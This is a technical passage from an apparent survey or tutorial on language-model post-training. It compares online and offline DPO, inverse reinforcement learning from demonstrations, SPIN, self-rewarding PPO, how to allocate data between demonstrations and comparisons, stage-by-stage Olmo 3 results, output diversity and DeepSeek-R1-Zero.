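The other two experiments removed the gap to test whether the benefit of online training disappeared too. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, which left little to plan. Online training improved the offline DPO policy's win rate by about one percentage point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that counts the reference summary's words only when they appear in the same order. A judge would need to know every reference summary, and anyone who knew them could copy them. Online training didn't improve the policy here, but a second epoch of offline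 DPO improved it slightly, so the offline policy still had room to improve.

These successful predictions are better evidence than the elimination of the other five hypotheses, because those could still be true in combination. But nearly all the experiments used one summarisation dataset and one family of fairly small models. GPT-4o judged most of the results and also labelled the training data for some experiments. Two-word summaries also differ from ordinary ones in ways other than how hard they are to write.

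The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough comparisons, because they would eventually determine the right policy everywhere. But Swamy and colleagues found that the gap stayed roughly constant at every dataset size they tried, and they suggest that even the full dataset was far too small. Online training is not always better. Malik and colleagues found that policies trained by reinforcement learning with good reward models did about as well as those trained with DPO.

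### Whether an implicit judge must learn to write

Swamy and colleagues also count the implicit reward's lower accuracy as evidence for their hypothesis, because they think it has to learn something more complicated. Razin, Lin and colleagues dispute this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the policy's chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With a margin of 2 and β at 1, that factor is 7.4. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer at most 7.4 times in a billion.

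They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO's loss generated no correct routes, even though it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the 98.0% for a separate reward model.

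Razin and colleagues instead blame DPO's sensitivity to exact wording. A separate reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of it, and sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. DPO changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the reward of one sentence can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. In a small experiment, both kinds of model learned perfectly to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. When the researchers reworded the answers, the separate reward models were always right, while DPO's implicit reward models were right only about 2% of the time.

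The difference was smaller on ordinary data. The team trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, with these average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | same dataset, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
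| UltraFeedback (chat) | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Separate reward models generalise better mainly when the task stays the same and the wording changes. The third row is evidence that they don't always generalise better. They also give different answers more widely spaced scores, which can speed up reinforcement learning.

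This weakens one piece of evidence for the generation–verification gap but doesn't refute the hypothesis. The theorem shows that a policy can judge well without writing well, whereas Swamy and colleagues wanted to explain why policies trained online write better. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may be part of the reason, and suggest that reliance on wording is another.

### When each method should win

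Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that both networks can represent the ideal solution. With unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, the result depends on which network is too limited:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
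| Yes | Yes | both methods are equally good |
| Yes | No | a reward model with RL is at least as good as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No | either can win; equal if both networks have the same limits |

The second row resembles the generation–verification gap, since the reward network can represent the right judge but the policy network can't represent the ideal writer. In that case, Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO may still do worse than RL with a reward model. They cite as a possible example the experiment with GPT-4o's labels, where online training from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. When both networks have the same limits, however, online DPO can beat both offline DPO and RL with a reward model, so fresh samples can help even when the judge isn't simpler than the writer.

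Shi and colleagues show that, with finite data, a separate reward model can be more accurate than DPO even when both networks are adequate. In their example, answers have two tokens and the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink to about k · log(d)/n, while DPO's error remains on the order of d/n. For instance, if d is 4,096 and 5% of the features matter, DPO's error would be about 2.4 times as large, ignoring constants. This is because the token values that DPO learns mix the reward with the reference model's behaviour, so they no longer depend on just a few features. The proof uses a fitting method that looks for a small set of features, which developers don't normally use to train reward models.

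The team checked their predictions with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, RL with a reward model beat online DPO. When they froze most of the reward model, online DPO won. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. These are small experiments built to match the theory, but they show that neither method is better in all conditions.

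### Judges and fresh samples in other tasks

Research on other tasks also suggests that training a model to judge can take less data than training one to imitate. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), which trains a verifier to choose among a policy's proposed actions, cites a proof about imitating experts who solve problems in different ways. With n examples, the imitator's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while a verifier's error can shrink at roughly 1/n. At these rates, four times as much data would halve the imitator's shortfall and quarter the verifier's error. But the two use different information, because the verifier learns from rewards recorded in the data and the imitator doesn't.

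A small judge isn't always good enough. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-32B as a judge improved its accuracy by 10%, while the same training barely improved Qwen3-1.7B. When the smaller model judged its own answers, the resulting rewards didn't improve it as a policy. Judging a summary of a Reddit post may take a much simpler function than judging mathematical work. The paper also reports that judges trained on the policy's own answers did better than judges trained on other models' answers.

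*Aletheia* (2026) compared offline and online training for models that judge code. In best-of-N selection, judges trained online with GRPO beat judges trained offline with DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points at 14 billion. More computation at inference narrowed the gap but didn't close it. For judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters, online training didn't noticeably change how well they generalised from easy problems to hard ones. The online judges trained on verifiable rewards, so every new sample received a fresh check. The argument that online training adds no information therefore doesn't apply to them, and their advantage doesn't explain why a reward model fitted to old comparisons helps.

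## Learning a reward model from demonstrations

DPO removes the separate reward model from training on comparisons, whereas Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, argue that the SFT stage would benefit from adding one. They argue that demonstrations, which developers normally use only for imitation, also carry information about what people want. They note that in other areas of reinforcement learning, inferring an expert's reward can work much better than copying the expert's actions.

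### From behaviour back to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with demonstrated behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For language models, the question is which reward would lead a KL-regularised policy to write what the demonstrators wrote. This gives a two-level problem:

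- outer level: choose r to maximise the average of log π_r(y | x) over the demonstrations
- inner level: π_r is the policy that maximises Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The outer level has the same objective as SFT, except that the policy must now be optimal for some reward. The inner level is the objective of the RL step, so its solution is the familiar formula in which the reference model's probabilities are multiplied by exp(r/β). Taking logarithms gives

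log π_r(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Raising a demonstration's score increases the second term. But raising the scores of all answers equally would achieve nothing, because Z(x) would grow to match. To make the demonstrations more probable, training has to raise their scores relative to those of other answers. The slope of log Z(x) shows which other answers matter, since it equals the average slope of r/β over the policy's own answers. The direction of improvement is therefore

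(1/β) × [ average slope of r on demonstrations − average slope of r on the policy's answers ]

This resembles reward-model training on comparisons, with a demonstration as the preferred answer and a sample from the policy as the rejected one. The algorithm alternates between the two levels:

1. Take a batch of prompts with their demonstrations, and have the current policy write its own answer to each.
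2. Adjust the reward model to raise the demonstrations' scores and lower those of the policy's answers.
3. Train the policy on the new reward, with the KL penalty, and return to the first step.

### One update on the child's question

In the invented example, suppose again that 80 of 100 demonstrators write B, the textbook answer, and 20 write A, the clear one. The policy and the reference both start as the SFT model, all scores start at zero, and β is 1. If a demonstration is A and the policy writes B, the program raises A's score and lowers B's. If both are B, the two changes cancel. Averaged over all such pairs, each score changes in proportion to the answer's share of the demonstrations minus its probability under the policy. With a step size of 1, the first update is:

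| Answer | Share of demonstrations | Probability under the policy | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear and correct | 20% | 20% | 0 | 18.8% |
| B, correct but in textbook language | 80% | 69.9% | +0.101 | 72.6% |
| C, drifts into another question | 0% | 10% | −0.100 | 8.5% |
| D, flattering and wrong | 0% | 0.1% | −0.001 | 0.09% |

C's score fell because the policy generated it and the demonstrators didn't, not because a labeler rejected it. D's score barely moved because the policy almost never generates it. If a later error in the reward model led the policy to generate D often, D would start appearing among the samples and its score would fall faster. An ordinary reward model isn't corrected this way until someone collects new comparisons.

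Repeated updates bring the policy to the demonstrators' own frequencies, 20% A and 80% B. B then scores 0.13 higher than A because the SFT model produced A exactly as often as the demonstrators but slightly underproduced B. In general, the learned reward is β · log [ πᴱ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] plus a constant for each prompt, where πᴱ is the demonstrators' policy. This reward is a proxy for how demonstrators behave relative to the reference model. It tracks people's preferences only to the extent that demonstrators write more of what people prefer than the reference model does.

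With an unrestricted reward, IRL therefore ends where SFT would. Li and colleagues give an example in which the two differ. A reference model gives three answers equal probability, and the only demonstration is the third. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, IRL gives it only exp(R/β) / [2 + exp(R/β)], which is 58% when R equals β, and leaves 21% on each of the others. This may preserve useful abilities from pretraining, but it depends on the limit on the reward, without which IRL would also move towards 100%.

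### Two versions of the method

Li and colleagues turn the theory into two algorithms. Reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT) trains a separate reward model and then a policy, and needs about the same resources as ordinary RLHF. Implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT) replaces the score with β times a log ratio of probabilities, as DPO does. IRFT needs no more memory than SFT, but it takes extra time because the model must also generate answers.

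They prove that both algorithms approach a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective, but say they don't know which policy this produces. For their experiments, they simplified RFT by training the reward model once on the whole dataset and then training the policy, because alternating between the two takes a lot of compute. This version never samples from the improved policy, so it lacks the correction that would catch D.

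The RFT experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, a 1-billion-parameter reward model and the preferred answers from HH-RLHF. The team first fine-tuned the policy on all 160,000 of these answers, then selected the 10,000 that an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model scored highest. After RFT on this selection, the policy scored higher on average than after further SFT on it. But the same 7-billion-parameter model also scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would notice an improvement.

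A second test measured whether the models had learned to tell good answers from bad ones. None of them was trained on the rejected answers in HH-RLHF. On held-out pairs, the SFT model gave higher probability on average to the rejected answers, while the RFT and IRFT models gave higher probability to the preferred ones. Lowering the probability of a model's own answers can therefore help it avoid answers that people reject, at least on this dataset.

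### Results on larger models

For IRFT, the team started from a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, that had already been through SFT. They trained it on 50,000 demonstrations from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues written by a language model, and tested it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and maths. They varied how often the model wrote new answers. Grouping the runs by total training makes them easier to compare:

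| Passes through the demonstrations | Rounds of new answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 0 | 59.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 60.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 60.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 59.85 |
| 4 | 2 | 61.02 |
| 4 | 10 | 61.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 60.25 |

The runs with one and two rounds are equivalent to SPIN, a self-play method that also treats demonstrations as better than the model's own answers. The best new setting beat SPIN by 0.01 points. On a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best setting reached 37.69, compared with 37.27 for both the starting model and SFT. These differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of them is due to chance. The table for the larger model has no result for continued SFT because earlier work had found that it made this model worse.

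Zeng and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Li's, report larger differences in their 2026 tutorial. They started both the policy and a separate reward model from a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on UltraChat. In each round, they trained the reward model to score UltraChat's answers above the policy's, then trained the policy on that reward. They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups:

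| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| IRL with a separate reward model | 6.33 | 6.60 |

The starting model scored 5.37. On RewardBench, which Malik and colleagues later rebuilt, the IRL reward model also ranked answers more accurately than SPIN's implicit reward or the SFT model's log probabilities did. This is the best evidence here that demonstrations alone can produce a useful reward model.

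SPIN's collapse in the second round, which the tutorial doesn't explain, makes the comparison harder to interpret. After one round, IRL led SPIN by only 0.17 points. In the earlier experiment with Zephyr, a second round had improved SPIN's average from 60.32 to 61.02, but the starting models and tests were different.

### When self-play is just imitation

The SPIN paper describes its method as a game between two players. One learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's answers, and the other learns to write answers that the first can't distinguish from demonstrations. In practice, a single network plays both parts and trains on DPO's loss, with the previous round's model as the reference.

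Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of SPIN, which drops the logistic function from the loss, has exactly the same expected gradient as SFT. Its gradient has two parts. The first raises the log probability of the demonstrations, as SFT does. The second lowers the log probability of answers drawn from the current policy, and its average is zero:

Σ π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

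The first step uses the fact that the slope of log π is the slope of π divided by π. Weighting by π cancels the division and leaves the slope of the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1. For example, if there are only two answers, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the slopes of their log probabilities with respect to p are 1/p and −1/(1 − p). Multiplying each slope by its answer's probability gives +1 and −1, which add to zero.

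The result holds for any policy network, whereas the team's equivalence theorem for comparisons requires policies and reward models to represent the same functions. The result also applies to the gradient that Li and colleagues derive for IRFT if the network being trained is the policy itself, as it was in their experiments. In that case, the negative examples add only random variation, so any systematic advantage over SFT must come from departures from this idealised gradient.

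The logistic function causes one departure from SFT, because it gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well. With unequal weights, the changes for the model's own answers no longer have to cancel out. At the start, when the model still equals its reference, every pair has the same weight, so the expected update still points in the same direction as SFT's.

The cancellation also requires samples from the current policy, but SPIN trains on one set of answers for a whole round. As the policy changes, the update pushes it away from the earlier model's answers. In the example, the update would keep suppressing C after the policy had mostly stopped writing it. If old answers were the main source of the gains, fewer rounds of sampling should have helped. In the Zephyr results, five rounds did better than one but eight did worse, so there is no clear pattern to support this explanation.

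The theorem doesn't cover methods with a separate reward model, so neither explanation is needed for them. A separate network might find a simple rule that distinguishes demonstrations from model answers and apply it to prompts without demonstrations. This is the generation–verification gap again, and Swamy and colleagues point out that it was the classical argument for IRL over imitation.

Zeng and colleagues point to the way errors compound in imitation, and argue that a learned reward can still guide a model in contexts that the demonstrations don't cover. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies directly to text, because a language model can't delete a bad token and practise recovering from it. But a model can write a correction later in the answer, so a learned reward may still have some benefit.

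### A reward from two existing models

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, avoid training a reward model altogether. They take the log ratio between two models that the developer already has:

r(x, y) = log [ π_SFT(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ]

An answer scores well if SFT made it more probable and badly if SFT made it less so. PPO then moves the policy further in the same direction. If the base model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.65 and 0.05, their scores are 0.69, 1.25, −1.87 and −3.91. D now scores lowest, even though nobody has rejected it. With the SFT model as the reference and β at 1, the optimal policy writes C only 0.5% of the time, down from 10%. But it also writes A 14% of the time, down from 20%, because SFT had increased B's probability more than A's. The method exaggerates what SFT taught, including the demonstrators' textbook style.

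The reward can score answers to any prompt, so developers can use prompts that have no demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on Tülu 2's demonstrations and taking the prompts for PPO from UltraFeedback. These were the average scores on tests of instruction following, maths, graduate-level science and conversation:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Base model | 21.81 |
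| SFT | 29.96 |
| Extended SFT | 24.22 |
| SPIN | 28.29 |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 32.43 |

SPIN did worse than SFT here. Most of Self-Rewarding PPO's lead over SFT came from instruction following and conversation, while the maths score rose only from 46.47 to 46.93. On AlpacaEval, the conversation test, the win rate rose from 4.60% to 13.23%, but after adjusting for answer length it rose only from 8.95% to 12.47%, so some of the raw gain probably came from longer answers. On Llama 3 8B, the method again improved instruction following, but accuracy on the science questions with step-by-step reasoning fell from 25.67% to 18.30%.

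### When the model writes better than the demonstrator

SPIN and both of Li and colleagues' methods are based on the assumption that a demonstration is better than whatever the model writes. Zeng and colleagues consider this reasonable when the demonstrations are of high quality, but Zhang and colleagues warn that relying on the assumption when it is false can make a model worse. Even at the start of the invented example, in 16% of pairs B is the demonstration and A is the model's answer, so the program raises the score of B, the worse answer.

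The problem grows as the model improves. After the RL step with β = 1, the example's policy produced A 65% of the time and B 31%. If a developer then started IRL on the original demonstrations, the first update would lower A's score by 0.45 and raise B's by 0.49. Training would undo much of what the model had learned from the comparisons. Self-Rewarding PPO doesn't label individual answers as worse, but its reward still depends on the demonstrators' choices.

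This makes the method less useful in the situation that led Meta to stop collecting demonstrations for Llama 2, when its SFT model's answers were often as good as those written by people. The premise is safer when a stronger model writes the demonstrations, which may have helped in the UltraChat experiments. Their results don't show what would happen with weaker demonstrators.

### Training on demonstrations and comparisons together

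Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, use both kinds of data to fit one reward. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), maximises

α × (log probability of the demonstrations under π_r) + (log probability of the labelers' choices under r)

where π_r is again the optimal policy for the reward r. Setting α to zero gives ordinary RLHF, in which only comparisons shape the reward. If the developer keeps both terms but drops the requirement that the policy be optimal for r and trains the policy directly, the result is DPO with an added SFT term, weighted by α. With α at zero, that version becomes plain DPO.

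The team argues for combining the data because comparisons may be scarce or noisy. If a labeler mistakenly rejects one of two equally good answers, ordinary RLHF can learn a large difference between them, even when the demonstrations contain both equally often. The team also accepts that demonstrations alone can't determine people's preferences precisely, especially on safety, where the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers matters most.

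In the invented example, demonstrators never write D, which gives the reward model information about D that the comparisons lack. But the two sources conflict on A and B. If 88% of labelers prefer A, comparisons alone put its score 2 points above B's. Giving equal weight to demonstrations that favour B by 80 to 20 reduces the lead to about 0.8. If we count only A and B, the policy would then write A 39% of the time instead of 68%. The weight α sets how much the demonstrators' habits count relative to the labelers' judgments, and the data don't determine its right value.

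Zeng and colleagues tested the combined reward on RewardBench. They trained one reward model on UltraFeedback's comparisons and another on those comparisons plus UltraChat's demonstrations, treating the SFT model's answers as the rejected ones. Adding the demonstrations raised average accuracy from 71.15% to 72.63%. The improvement was mainly in reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.22% to 76.75%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 56.58% to 55.37%, and it stayed at about 64% on safety, which the AIHF paper had said demonstrations alone couldn't teach.

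## What each stage adds when it is measured

RewardBench scores measure the reward model, not the assistant the full pipeline produces. To measure InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers compare answers from models at each stage of training with those of the largest SFT model. The test prompts came from customers whose requests the team had kept out of the training data.

GPT-3 gave the worst answers. Putting a good prefix before the prompt improved them, SFT improved them further, and reinforcement learning improved them again. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a prefix 71% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining, so pleasing these customers this way required much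 less computation than building a bigger base model.

The test could have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written the prompts for earlier versions of it. But the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, or when labelers who had produced no training data did the judging.

Other measures gave less consistent results. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT gave made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. In the human evaluation, the SFT model was the least toxic, but labelers liked its answers least, possibly because they were very short or degenerate.

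InstructGPT beat the SFT model about 73% of the time. That figure reflects everything OpenAI added after SFT, including rankings for 33,000 prompts and 12 times as much computation as SFT used. It doesn't show whether more demonstrations would have been an equally good use of the labelers' time.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) held the number of training examples fixed and varied the share that were demonstrations. They did more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were demonstrations. The rest were comparisons, which they used for DPO after SFT. They repeated part of the study with KTO, another method that needs no separate reward model.

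They trained models for one task at a time:

| Task | Measure |
|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference |
| Helpful answers | how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference |
| Following precise instructions | automatic checks on the IFEval benchmark |
| School maths | correct answers on the GSM8K benchmark |

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, results generally improved as the share of comparisons grew, and about three comparisons per demonstration worked well. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. In maths, even the best mix improved only modestly on SFT alone.

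The trend did not hold with zero demonstrations. When the team applied DPO directly to base models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but improved only modestly in maths. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO improved results on analytical tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%.

Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers from each version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The base model often answered a maths problem with a single word or phrase, even when told to work step by step. With DPO alone, the model gave some step-by-step answers but didn't learn the required format. SFT on 1,000 demonstrations followed by DPO on another 9,000 examples gave much better results for the same total budget.

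DPO's loss suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a base model gives a one-word answer 99.8% of the time and writes each of two worked solutions, one right and one wrong, 0.1% of the time. A comparison of the two solutions affects only the odds between them. Training could raise those odds to 7.4 to 1 while the solutions' combined probability stayed at 0.2%, and the model would still nearly always give a one-word answer. Training on a demonstration of the correct solution raises its probability relative to every other answer, including the one-word answer.

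The team gives a similar explanation, that DPO penalises the model for moving towards a style its reference model rarely uses. Weakening that penalty helped slightly in maths, as expected if this explanation is right.

### What the examples cost

Counting examples treats a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues also compared their prices, using their own bills for synthetic maths data and published estimates for human work:

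| Source | One demonstration | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, early 2025 | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |
| People | $0.50–$1.00 | $0.67 |

At these prices, 2,500 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons would cost about $14 from GPT-4o and between $6,300 and $7,500 from people. A GPT-4o demonstration costs about twice as much as a GPT-4o comparison. The team estimates that the ratio for people is between 2:1 and 1:1, but the prices it quotes imply 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, so a human demonstration could cost less than a human comparison.

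The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact cost ratio. When the team simulated ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, it was usually better to buy comparisons after some initial SFT. Demonstrations were better only when the budget was small or they were much cheaper than comparisons. But the estimates may not apply to specialist work, where a demonstration from a doctor or lawyer could cost far more than one from a crowd worker.

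The study covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and it uses DPO and KTO instead of a reward model and an RL step. The best division could be different for full RLHF. A reward model can score the policy's new answers to any number of prompts, which might make each comparison more valuable, but it might also need more comparisons before it is reliable.

### Stage-by-stage scores from Olmo 3

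Few developers publish a model after each stage of its training. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but people supplied very little of the feedback:

| Stage | Data | Source of the standard |
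|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 2.3 million demonstrations | answers from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, filtered for errors |
| DPO | 200,000 comparisons | an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model counts as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| RL | about 105,000 prompts | automatic checks for maths, code and precise instructions; a model judge for chat |

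Nobody judged the individual pairs in the DPO stage. The team assumed the larger model's answer would usually be better. These comparisons therefore test whether a contrast between two answers is useful, but they don't test whether human preferences are useful.

The next table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter model. The RL stage originally ran for 750 steps, and the team later extended it to 2,300 for a version called Olmo 3.1:

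| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
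| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

No stage improved everything. DPO brought the largest gain in chat and most of the gain in programming, though it slightly reduced the model's ability to follow precise instructions. Reinforcement learning more than made up for that loss, but as it continued, the chat score fell back to exactly its level after SFT, and factual recall ended lower than it had started.

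Some of these changes are too small to interpret. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation was 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval. A simple explanation for the IFEval gain is that the RL prompts contained conditions taken from IFEval. The table begins after SFT, so it doesn't measure what SFT contributed.

A separate experiment helps to explain what the comparisons added. Fine-tuning the SFT model further on the larger Qwen model's answers made its performance worse, but using the same kind of answers as the preferred half of each DPO pair improved it. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate everything about an answer, whereas DPO teaches it from the differences between two answers, so the weaker model's mistakes became useful training data.

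The stages also affect each other. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (RL) helped more after DPO than directly after SFT. The table gives the gain from RL after DPO, which might have been smaller or larger in another pipeline.

### Better answers to new tasks, but less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested how well each stage prepares a model for inputs unlike its training data, which Olmo 3's scores don't show. Their paper, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compares SFT, best-of-16 sampling and RLHF on versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with GPT-4 as the judge.

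Kirk and colleagues trained summarisation models on Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. RLHF beat SFT on both, and best-of-16 beat RLHF. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so neither RLHF nor best-of-16 reduced the drop. The reward model still predicted 71.6% of preferences on news, compared with 75.8% on Reddit posts, so Kirk and colleagues attribute best-of-16's decline to the SFT model that wrote the summaries.

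They also tested instruction-following models. RLHF again gave better answers than SFT on every test set. On AlpacaEval, which differed only moderately from the training data, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts was about the same for both methods, although RLHF's lead in direct comparisons grew by about 3.5 points. On instructions with several connected steps, RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's. RLHF therefore generalised better mainly when the new task was very different from the training data.

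However, RLHF reduced the variety of answers. The team sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning. On both measures, the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone can't have caused that similarity.

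In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty reduced both variety and quality, although it should have preserved more of the SFT model's variety. With a strong enough penalty, the optimum is the SFT model itself, so the training runs may have ended far from the optimum. The team also found no clear difference in variety among the instruction-following models, possibly because its measures suit short texts better than long ones.

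Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They measured differences in meaning between 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 tasks. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety:

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
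| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Olmo 3 Instruct answers without a long chain of reasoning, and RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3 Think, SFT caused nearly all of the loss of variety, the opposite of what the summarisation experiment might suggest. Karouzos and colleagues think the data matter more than the method. Two models wrote all of Think's demonstrations, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Comparing Think and Instruct doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model and recovered some of the variety that model had lost.

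Losing variety can be an improvement. If a policy stops producing answers like C, which responds to the child's question with more questions, its answers become more alike and more useful. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. On IFEval, 83% of the loss remained, so the models had mostly lost variety in their good answers. On a set of programming tasks, only 38% remained, so most of the loss came from the models making fewer kinds of mistakes.

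The trade-off was clearest in fiction. Variety fell by 63% in both Think and Instruct, but a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero, whose training included no reward for good fiction, kept all of the base model's variety but won only about half of the comparisons.

### Skipping SFT

The best-known attempt to skip SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company trained a large base model with reinforcement learning alone, using rules that checked the final answer and the format to set the reward. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. It learned to write long chains of reasoning without seeing any demonstrations of them during this training.

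The reasoning was hard to read, though, and often mixed languages. For its main model, R1, DeepSeek began with SFT on a few thousand readable worked examples, which it called cold-start data, and then used reinforcement learning. R1's output was much easier to read. But DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, a much larger round of SFT and a second round of reinforcement learning that included learned reward models, so we can't attribute the difference between the two finished models to the cold-start data alone.

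According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's report presents initial SFT as necessary for the reinforcement learning that follows. R1-Zero's results support the weaker claim that a strong base model could learn to solve problems without SFT, but that demonstrations helped make the solutions presentable.

Olmo 3's RL-Zero models are smaller, and their results are less impressive. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues measured first-attempt accuracy of 49–61% for the RL-Zero versions, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The RL-Zero models could solve nearly all the problems, but unreliably: they got 94–97% of them right at least once in 16 attempts. Some versions had trained on code or instructions instead of maths, so the lower scores don't all represent failures to learn the task.

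A base model may already have seen demonstrations. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in the last part of Olmo 3's pretraining to prepare the model for later stages. So even when SFT is skipped, reinforcement learning may start from a model that has already been trained to imitate an assistant.

R1-Zero's success depended on a reward that stays accurate however strange the answers become. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution can grade a base model's output as reliably as an SFT model's, provided it can find the answer in the text. A learned reward model may not be as reliable on a base model's output, because developers usually train it on comparisons of an SFT model's answers.

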